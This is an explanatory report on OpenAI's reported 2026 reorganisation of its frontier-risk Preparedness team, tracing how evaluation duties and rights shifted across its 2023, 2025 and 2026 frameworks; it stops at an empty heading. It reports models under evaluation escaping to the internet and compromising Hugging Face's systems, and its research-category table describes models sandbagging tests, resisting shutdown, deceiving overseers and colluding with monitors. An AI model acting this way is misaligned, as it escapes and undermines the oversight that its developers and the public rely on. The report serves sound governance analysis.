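# Breaking up a frontier-risk evaluation team: what changes when safety testing moves into development and subject groups

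## What a frontier-risk evaluation team does, and what changed at OpenAI in 2026

Frontier-risk evaluation means testing whether a company's most capable AI models could cause or enable catastrophic harm. Such harms include a biological weapon made with a model's help, large-scale break-ins to computer networks, and a model escaping human control. Companies that build these models commonly run the tests themselves before release and publish the results in a safety report. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave this work to a group called the Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denies disbanding it.

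This dispute is partly about a word and partly about how a company organizes the people who look for catastrophic risks. How they are organized affects who first learns of a dangerous result and whether that person can act on it.

### From a test to a release decision

When a newly trained model seems unusually good at programming, evaluators want to know whether it could carry out serious cyberattacks. They place it in an isolated computing environment, give it the tools an attacker would have and set it tasks such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to the next. They often weaken the model's safeguards first, because if it refused the tasks, they wouldn't learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. This makes the testing hazardous. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*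 (2026), models under evaluation with reduced safeguards reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The tests produce scores and transcripts, and someone then has to judge whether these show a dangerous capability. For this, OpenAI uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. It defines two, High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025.

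Comparing a score with a threshold takes judgement. Suppose the imaginary model completed seven of ten attack tasks. It may have failed the other three only because of a clumsy tool that an engineer could fix in an afternoon, or the seven successes may all have involved flaws that any textbook describes. Depending on the explanation, evaluators could judge the same score to be above or below the threshold. Real findings also require this kind of judgement. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, OpenAI and Anthropic had each concluded that their best models were close to giving non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons. That conclusion leaves open how close a model must be before a company should act.

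Suppose the imaginary model is rated High. The company now needs safeguards: refusals, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and tighter security around the model's files. Testers try to defeat these safeguards, and the danger that remains is the residual risk. Senior leaders then decide whether to release, restrict, delay or shelve the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy applies even before release. It commits the company to "halt further development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune noted that the details of the policy are voluntary, though the European Union's AI Act requires frontier companies to adopt a policy of this kind.

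That sequence contains three jobs: running the tests, judging the results and deciding what to do. At OpenAI different people do these jobs, at least on paper, though news coverage tends to attribute all three to "the team". Evaluators run the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and makes recommendations. Top management decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group's chair was handling "all of the evaluation calls about what [risk] mitigations are necessary".

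So a company could spread its testers across other groups without changing who judges the results. It could also keep the testing team intact but give that judgement to someone with a launch date to meet, a change that would attract less press and might matter more.

Before any of this, someone has to decide which models count as frontier models, and whoever decides can reduce the evaluators' workload without changing the team. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. Obsolete compared this with an earlier case in which OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before a safety report that classed it as a frontier model.

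### Three ways to arrange the evaluators

A standalone team has its own head and staff, covers all catastrophic risks, and sits apart from the groups that build the models. Its evaluators report to another evaluator. The head sees the biology and cybersecurity results together, and regulators know whom to ask for answers. The drawback is the team's distance from model development. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), though mostly critical of OpenAI, fairly points out that a central function can become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on", while the people closest to the models write none of the assessments.

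Embedded evaluators work inside a development group or a subject group such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. They hear about a planned training run when their colleagues do, and can press for a change while it is still easy to make. Many security organisations have moved in this direction and called it an improvement, as The Next Web observed. But an embedded evaluator may depend for promotion on a manager who wants the model released soon, and if every evaluator is embedded, nobody is responsible for assessing all the risks together.

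The mixed form keeps a lead for each subject and puts all the leads under one head of safety. It is meant to keep testers close to developers, as embedding does, while giving one person a view of all the work. Whether it succeeds depends on details that an organisation chart usually leaves out: whether the head of safety controls the leads' staffing and pay or only receives their reports, whether the testers sit with the head or with the developers, and to whom the head reports. Two companies with the same chart could therefore have quite different amounts of independence.

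### The Preparedness team from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI formed the Preparedness team when it replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The division's head, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July 2023, and the company had given up looking for a replacement. Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of AI models, Superalignment the problem of AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness the safety assessments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products run. Aleksander Mądry, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first head of Preparedness. The first Preparedness Framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

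Mądry led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Days later, a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety concerns. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power. This is one anonymous opinion, and the speaker may have had a grievance, but it suggests that the team's standing depended heavily on its leader.

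Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. In the spring of 2025 Candela left too, to become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI again announced nothing, and the news came out through Candela's LinkedIn page.

Commenting on that departure in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, held a one-year rotating post. The spokesperson also said that preparedness work now ran across multiple teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. That statement could have supported much the same headline as the Financial Times's report of a break-up sixteen months later.

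Spreading the work across groups caused problems even then, if one former employee's account is typical. Safety procedures were "very siloed", this person wrote to Obsolete: "I could never really tell what we had promised". The complaint covers the employee's whole time at OpenAI, so the 2025 reorganisation cannot be the only cause. But one would expect this kind of confusion when several groups are each responsible for part of a commitment.

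In February 2026 OpenAI returned the team to a single leader, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. He held the role for about five months. None of the team's three heads, Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro, stayed in the post for a year, and about ten months passed between Candela's exit and Scandinaro's arrival. The team was therefore already unsettled before the changes of summer 2026.

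### The merger of July and the reported break-up

The summer's changes began one level higher, in the leadership of safety systems. On 10 July 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation that joined safety to research. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title would expand to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

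Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened to match, so the company faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen added that safety work needed an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. If a company launches every few weeks, a separate team that receives each model near the end will constantly be asking for delays. Bringing the evaluators in earlier is a sensible response. But a company that mainly wanted fewer delays would make the same change, and it's impossible to tell from the memo which motive OpenAI had.

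Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. According to Stan, Heidecke's job had covered model alignment, the rule-based reward systems that shape a model's behaviour in training, and the company's preparedness evaluations. By that description, tests for catastrophic risk were already part of a wider safety department before July.

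The argument began in mid-August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's account of that report, responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with biological risk and cybersecurity assigned separately, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* (The Verge) and *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* (CTech) describe the same division. All three articles retell the Financial Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct.

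CTech also quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who defended the restructuring. He said that advances in the technology called for "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen made the same argument. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI also described the change as part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock-market listing, after Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

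If the aim was to integrate safety testing into development, evaluators should attend more meetings, starting earlier in the process, and their number should hold steady or grow. If the aim was to look lean to investors, there would probably be fewer managers and, in time, fewer tests. A company can want both. Headcount and test coverage over the following year would help distinguish these aims, so an outsider judging the change should ask for those figures before asking about motives.

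OpenAI denied this on 18 August, when a spokesperson told both Engadget and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

After OpenAI's denial, Engadget rewrote its headline and apologised for inaccurate information. It added that it understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. The Next Web kept its article and put a note above it reporting the denial. It added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the assignment of biology and cybersecurity to senior staff was not in dispute.

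### Three other teams that OpenAI closed

Much of the alarm in August arose because OpenAI seemed to be repeating itself. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and other accounts add Mission Alignment. The count is right, but it leaves out that these teams did different work, so closing each one removed something different.

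Superalignment was a research group that looked for ways people could control an AI more intelligent than themselves before such a system arrived. OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the effort, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. OpenAI dissolved the group in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about preparedness and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Dissolving Superalignment ended the group's search for future methods, but the Preparedness team continued to test models awaiting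 release.

AGI Readiness was closer to an advisory office. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, warning that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. OpenAI absorbed the team into other departments. Fortune (2024) reported that some of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Brundage did not specify where the remaining staff would go. This is the closest precedent for 2026, because in both cases OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere. It also shows how hard it is to track such work after it moves.

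OpenAI created Mission Alignment, a team of seven employees, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 it broke up the team, moved the staff to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) instead quotes OpenAI describing the job as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the site Ftrain quotes another wording of the same TechCrunch report, in which the team existed to communicate the mission to the public and to employees. That is similar to Platformer's account, and seven people is a small number for the larger task, so despite its name, Mission Alignment was probably a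 communications and culture group.

Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment, and neither Mission Alignment nor AGI Readiness measured dangerous capabilities in models being prepared for release, so CTech is wrong to call those two teams "predecessors" of Preparedness. The 2026 change matters more to a regulator than the earlier ones did because a company can still keep the promises in its safety framework after closing a research programme, but not if nobody runs the tests.

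### After the denial

On 10 August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that the company had halted some "internal activities" with a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose. Later, on the day of the denial, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a training pause and new security protocols in response to the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the August decision about the new model, and did not claim any link between that decision and the reorganisation. The episode is decent evidence that someone at OpenAI could still slow work down after the end of July, but weak evidence about the evaluators' influence, because a chief executive alarmed by a public break-in might have ordered the same pause without an evaluation team.

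Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time. The chair rotates yearly, so Agarwal may have handed it on before she left. Still, within a few weeks OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and a former chair of the group that judges test results, and it moved its head of preparedness to other work. One of Axios' sources called the wider executive departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership. That may be true of the sales side, but OpenAI still needs to replace what the safety leaders knew about its past tests and promises.

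In October, David Robinson criticized how OpenAI releases its products. He had led the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned after three and a half years there. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing with the models' abilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays those passages and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson repeated his charge that the culture is broken.

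Robinson's complaint is about pace and habit, and as reported, Robinson takes no position on whether the Preparedness team should exist. But the complaint raises a problem for both sides of the August argument. If rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care, restoring a standalone team would not create that time, and moving evaluators in among the developers would subject them to the same rush.

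### Which structure OpenAI now has

The rival accounts agree that the work continues and that senior people are responsible for it by subject, with separate people in charge of cybersecurity and biology. Engadget's understanding that Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness is also consistent with the Financial Times report. The accounts differ on whether the people who do this work still form a team.

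OpenAI does not appear to have a standalone team in the sense given earlier. Such a team needs its own head, but when reporters asked, OpenAI named its head of safety. Its statement describes three subject leads under one executive, which closely matches the mixed form. The three subjects also match the categories of catastrophic risk that OpenAI tracks under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that improves itself and may well be one of the three leads, though OpenAI has not said so.

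How much changed is hard to judge because accounts of the old arrangement differ. The Next Web wrote that "a named team owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold. But OpenAI's April 2025 account suggests that the Safety Advisory Group already made that judgment and that several teams did the testing. It is unclear whether Scandinaro brought some of this work back together between February and July. If the work was still spread out, having a single head was most of what made the group a team, and "the only change" was a large one. In that case, Engadget's reading and the Financial Times report can both be accurate.

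Two facts would show how independent testing is under the new arrangement. One is which teams the testers belong to. The Next Web wrote that "senior people inside the teams shipping the product" make the decisions, but the reports it was retelling said only "existing teams". Those existing teams could be safety groups that already worked for Jain, in which case the change mostly removed a layer of management. If they are development groups, the testers are embedded evaluators, and Jain's control over them depends on how much say she has in their pay and assignments.

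The other is Jain's own reporting line. In July she was interim head and reported to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. By August OpenAI had dropped "interim" from her title. If the reporting lines have not otherwise changed since July, every lead for catastrophic risk is two levels below an executive who also has research goals to meet.

As head of preparedness, Scandinaro was responsible only for catastrophic risk. If Jain's post has the scope that Stan attributed to Heidecke's, she is also responsible for model alignment and reward systems, so the only person who sees all of the catastrophic risk has to divide her time among the three.

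## Listing the team's duties and rights before they are reassigned

Before a company divides an evaluation team's work among three subject leads and a head of safety, it should list the team's duties and its rights, meaning what it could demand from the rest of the company. Whether those four people can replace the team depends on both. Duties are easier to list because colleagues can see evaluators running tests. A right, such as sending a report straight to the board, may be used only a few times a year, so it can lapse in a reorganisation without anyone noticing for months.

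OpenAI is a good worked example because it has written down its rules three times, in December 2023, April 2025 and May 2026. Comparing the three texts also shows that several of the Preparedness team's written rights disappeared long before anyone reported a break-up.

### What the team had to do and could demand in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives the fullest description of the team's work. Under it, the team was responsible for keeping a scorecard with a risk level for each category of danger, before and after safeguards. It was also responsible for designing and running the evaluations behind the scores and collecting evidence of misuse. OpenAI wanted tests before, during and after training, and again whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

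Besides scoring, the team had to check that the boundaries between risk levels still made sense, forecast how the risks would change, and warn early when one was rising. It also had to watch for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks outside the existing categories, and argue for adding them to the list.

Every month, the team had to report on all of this to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, and include any protective steps it proposed. A monthly report also comes out when no release is awaiting approval, and slow changes are easier to discuss then. But the advisory group's chair, the leadership or the board could each change the frequency without revising the framework.

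OpenAI also described the report's route in two ways. In the framework, the report goes to all three recipients. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a summary in which the advisory group reviews all reports and then sends them to leadership and the board at the same time. A group that forwards a report can ask for changes first, so a list of rights should record whether evaluators send reports to the board themselves.

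The team's strongest right was to request a fast track, meaning urgent review of a report by the advisory group when a severe risk developed quickly. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and revises its forecast, so that it expects cybersecurity risk to reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. It puts the forecast in its report and requests the fast track. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, and training of the new model has to stop until there are adequate safeguards. The fast track thus gave evaluators a recognised way to get senior people to look at a risk even when no launch was pending.

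Some lesser rights are easy to miss. The team could ask other groups, such as Security and Policy Research, for safeguards to recommend in its reports. It also received a copy of any case the advisory group's chair passed to leadership, so it could check whether the recommendation still matched its findings.

OpenAI divided responsibility for two further promises among several groups. It promised to have qualified outsiders audit the scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The advisory group would decide how often, and the Preparedness team would coordinate the audits with a team called Trustworthy AI. OpenAI also promised safety drills, which rehearse a fast-moving emergency. The advisory group would call a drill at least once a year, and the Preparedness team would manage it. If a company lists only one owner for a promise like this, it may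 reassign the person who arranged the work and leave in place an owner who assumes someone else is handling it.

Names in such a list also go out of date. In its framework, OpenAI listed Superalignment among four examples of teams that Preparedness could call on. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment five months after publishing the framework and left the name in the text for another eleven months.

### The same duties in April 2025

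Turning a policy into a list of duties and rights requires going through it sentence by sentence and recording who performs each action, whether it is required or optional, what triggers it, and who receives the result. Passive sentences need particular care because they often don't state who acts. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results "are compiled into a Capabilities Report", but no sentence identifies who compiles them. The table applies this method to both versions.

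| Duty or right | Holder in December 2023 | What became of it in April 2025 | Holder in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the risk scorecard | Preparedness team | Became a Capabilities Report, due before each covered release | Nobody named; the Safety Advisory Group receives it |
| Design and run evaluations | Preparedness team | Stayed | "Our team", not identified |
| Check the boundaries between risk levels | Preparedness team | Stayed, as threat models with thresholds | "We"; the advisory group approves the threat models |
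| Forecast risks and give early warning | Preparedness team | Shrank to brief mentions of forecasts, with no early-warning duty | "We"; the advisory group recommends long-term investments |
| Watch for unknown risks | Preparedness team | Dropped; OpenAI now reviews five named research categories periodically | "We"; the advisory group receives the results |
| Send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and board | Preparedness team | Dropped | Nobody |
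| Request urgent review | Preparedness team | Stayed | "We" |
| Gather recommended safeguards from other teams | Preparedness team | Became a Safeguards Report | "We"; the advisory group assesses it |
| Propose changes to the framework | Preparedness or any other team | Stayed, with a review at least once a year | Proposer not named; the advisory group reviews proposals |
| Arrange independent audits of evaluations | Preparedness team with Trustworthy AI; the advisory group sets the frequency | Became outside testing "if we deem" that a release warrants it | "We" |
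| Hold safety drills at least yearly | Advisory group calls them; Preparedness team manages them | Lower priority, with no stated frequency | Nobody |
| Give the board documents without its asking | Not stated | Dropped; the board's committee can require reports | The committee has to ask |

The 2025 framework does not mention the Preparedness team. Most of the team's work remains, but OpenAI no longer assigns it to anyone below the Safety Advisory Group. That group now has more duties. It approves the threat models, decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model, reviews the reports on each covered release and can ask for deeper testing. The framework lists "the safety organization leader" as the group's partner in oversight.

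This matters for the August 2026 dispute because it meant OpenAI could move its evaluators, or go without a head of preparedness, without changing the framework.

There are decent reasons to write a policy this way. A company that reorganises every year would otherwise have to correct its framework constantly, and "we" arguably binds everyone. OpenAI also explained that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. One report per model suits frequent releases better than one per month. OpenAI wrote that it was shifting its attention from drills to continuous attempts to break its safeguards, which may well find more faults than a yearly exercise but don't rehearse what managers would do in an emergency. Unlike the 2023 text, the 2025 text also lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework, which OpenAI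 undertakes to investigate, so evaluators keep that right whichever department they move to.

Still, the changes were larger than OpenAI described. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, presented the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard under a new name. But OpenAI had promised to update the scorecard frequently, whereas the report is due when a release approaches. If evaluators discover a better prompting method between releases, the new framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board. Directors may never see a report unless they ask for one.

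The word "we" causes the most trouble in the rule on urgent review. The 2023 version explicitly gave the Preparedness team the right to request one. The 2025 version reads "we can request a fast track", where "we" could mean any employee, only the head of safety, or only the advisory group's members. An evaluator in a biology group who wants an urgent review, but whose manager would rather wait, needs to know in advance which meaning is correct.

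### The 2026 framework and its head of preparedness

OpenAI published a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, about two months before the reported break-up. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document did not replace the earlier rules, and OpenAI (2026) wrote the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

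This document doesn't identify the people who do the testing. Its chapter on the allocation of responsibility assigns compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. For more detail on who governs releases, it refers readers to the 2025 framework's appendix on decision-making, which doesn't mention an evaluation team either.

One line does give a specific post, the "Head of Preparedness", the right to propose changes to the document. Six other parties have the same right: the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department then decides which updates the document needs. The board of OpenAI Ireland and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, through its Safety and Security Committee, oversee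 material updates. Zico Kolter chairs that committee, and Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, has joined it, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also promised to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material update.

Engadget understood in August that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness and had no successor. If so, one of the seven proposers is missing. The practical loss is small, because the right is only to propose and the head of safety systems also has it.

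There is no public sign that OpenAI revised the document after July. The best evidence comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published policies. It monitors the web page that introduces the framework, which is about eight sentences long, and not the 20-page document itself. Its *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) has 22 entries between the first snapshot on 4 July and 30 September. ConductAtlas begins many of them by announcing that OpenAI had updated its framework, but the changes it describes involve loading indicators, page titles and links to other articles. For the last five entries, from 17 September on, it gives only the number of altered sentences.

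ConductAtlas later withdrew one of these records. *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) attributes the difference recorded on 5 September to ConductAtlas' own software. A September copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026) still shows the page's May date. All of this is weak evidence, because OpenAI could replace the document without changing the page. A regulator or employee can get better evidence by downloading the current document and checking whether section 7.1 still includes the head of preparedness. If it does, the list of proposers is out of date, as the 2023 framework was after Superalignment closed. OpenAI would not necessarily have broken its promise, since its lawyers may reasonably consider a vacant post immaterial.

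OpenAI can correct these gaps as it rewrites the Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August and dated most of the existing framework to December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That date may be right for the technical parts, but it is wrong for the division of duties, which OpenAI redrew in 2025. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, places its new model Astra at that level for cybersecurity and links to the framework announcement of April 2025.

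When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was working on a framework that would require structured safety documents before certain training runs could continue. It's unclear whether this framework is the promised rewrite or a separate text. Either would be a good place to name who writes those documents and who reads them.

### Which losses the break-up could have caused

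OpenAI's framework had dropped the monthly report, the team's own right to request urgent review, the promise of independent audits and the yearly drills more than fifteen months before the reported break-up. Critics can fairly object to their removal, but it was not an effect of the break-up. A more likely effect is the vacancy among those who may propose changes to the 2026 document, because that post existed in May and apparently had no holder by August.

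Texts can be a poor guide to what people do, because written duties can go undone and unwritten ones can continue for years. There is evidence of both at OpenAI. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had ignored its commitment to independent audits and the category of "unknown unknowns", which in Stein-Perlman's view never made sense. Stein-Perlman called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest". Stein-Perlman regards OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety and gives little detail to support these claims. If they are right, though, the 2025 revision removed some promises that had never protected anyone.

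The team's work also continued without a document requiring it. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a progress report for the Paris AI summit that its preparedness team was "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" dangerous capabilities. Two months later, the framework did not mention the team, but the team kept its staff and later got a new head.

The same is true of urgent review. On 7 August 2026, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the tests had taken place over the previous few days and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. The review was very fast, but OpenAI used "we" throughout the announcement and didn't mention the Preparedness team or the advisory group, so outsiders can't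 tell who did the work.

The reply is a good one. If the team kept writing the monthly report out of habit until July 2026 and then stopped, the reorganisation did end it, and comparing documents would not reveal that. A board member can check by asking for the dates of the last monthly report, the last request for urgent review, the last outside audit and the last drill. Reports that continued until June and then stopped would be strong evidence against the new arrangement, but if the last one dates from 2024, the break-up did not cause them to stop.

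The written duties and rights matter even where practice differs from them, because unwritten habits depend on the people who have them, and the Preparedness team changed heads repeatedly. A new subject lead inherits only what the company wrote down and what departing colleagues remember to mention.

### A list to complete before the team moves

Whoever compiles the list should start with the company's published commitments, but these will not be complete. The compiler should also ask the evaluators what they did in the past year that no policy required, and ask the people who receive their work what they would miss if it stopped. The list is more useful if it records when someone last performed each duty or used each right. If nobody ever has, the company can start doing so or openly drop the item, but it should not assign it to a new owner as though it were already in practice.

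Each entry needs a new holder, a deputy, a deadline and a recipient. The holder should be one named person, so that someone is accountable if a report is late. The deputy must be able to act without asking the holder, who may be on leave or have resigned. The deadline should be a date or an event that anyone can recognise. The result should go directly to the recipient, not through someone who might soften it.

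The list below is for an imaginary company that has an advisory group like OpenAI's and one head of safety over separate leads for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A real list would use people's names instead of job titles, and the deadlines are only suggestions.

| Duty or right | New holder | Deputy | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one scorecard for all risks | Chief evaluator | Biology lead | First of each month | Advisory group |
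| Design and run tests in each subject | That subject's lead | Senior evaluator in the subject | Agreed points in training, and before release | Chief evaluator and advisory group |
| Check that thresholds still fit | That subject's lead | Chief evaluator | Every six months | Advisory group |
| Forecast when models will cross a threshold | Forecasting lead | Chief evaluator | Before each large training run | Head of safety and security chief |
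| Watch for risks outside the three subjects | One senior evaluator with time set aside | Forecasting lead | Every three months | Advisory group |
| Send the monthly report | Chief evaluator | Cybersecurity lead | Fifth of each month, launch or no launch | Advisory group, leadership and board committee, all at once |
| Request urgent review | Each subject lead, independently | That lead's senior evaluator | Chair answers within one working day | Advisory group's chair, with a copy to the board committee |
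| Obtain safeguard proposals from other teams | Safeguards lead | Chief evaluator | Ten working days after a request | Advisory group |
| Propose changes to the safety framework | Chief evaluator | Any subject lead | At any time, and at the yearly review | Advisory group and board committee |
| Arrange independent audits | Audit coordinator | Compliance chief | Yearly | Board committee |
| Organise safety drills | Drill coordinator | Security chief | Yearly | Leadership and board committee |

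The outgoing head of the team should go through the finished list with each new holder, and both should sign the entry. Until they sign, the duty stays with the old team, and the company should not close the team while it still has duties.

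## Giving every risk an owner when the work is split by subject

A company can give every duty on its list to a named person and still leave some risks without an owner. If one lead tests for biological risk and another for cyber risk, both may do thorough work while neither tests for a danger that requires biological and cyber abilities together. Specialists still bring advantages to subject groups, so this gap is not a reason to keep them out.

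### What specialists contribute

Writing a good test requires knowing how an attack would proceed. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of developing and using a weapon, from the first idea to release, and the experts who wrote them included questions on fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. A generalist might have written a quiz on published facts, which a model could pass without being able to help in a laboratory.

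Specialists are also better at noticing when a score is misleading. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material in training. The company built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further assessments led by security experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Together, these results convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level.

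A standalone team can also employ biologists and security experts, but moving them into subject groups gives them daily contact with colleagues in their own field, who hear about new methods of attack early. This is a difference of degree, and a company has to weigh it against the gaps in coverage that the split creates.

### Risks without a named lead

The three subject leads OpenAI described in August 2026 match the Tracked Categories in its 2025 framework, the risks it measures before every covered release. The framework also has five Research Categories, which OpenAI believes could contribute to severe harm. It either cannot yet measure these rigorously or worries about them mainly because they could weaken its defences against other risks.

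| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked subject |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in a safety test than in real use, for example by hiding an ability | Find test methods that overcome it, or assume the highest plausible score |
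| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it or sabotage controls | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

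OpenAI's August statement mentioned no lead for any of the five, and it is unclear whether they have leads now. The company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident and its September announcement about Astra both discuss models that act alone and get around controls, but neither names anyone responsible for those risks. OpenAI may have assigned the risks internally without saying so.

The gap is wider when compared with the company's legal commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference. The August statement mentioned no lead for manipulation either. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. That is a fair reason not to give it to an evaluator, but someone still has to be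 responsible for the monitoring.

OpenAI's thresholds are also less developed for the risks without a named lead. In the same document, it calls its loss-of-control levels "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and it is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) also took an exploratory approach to misalignment before adding further protocols to its framework in September 2025.

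A full-time lead for every immature category would arguably be wasteful. The periodic review that OpenAI promises is a sensible amount of work for a distant risk, provided a particular person has to do it.

### How acceptable risks combine

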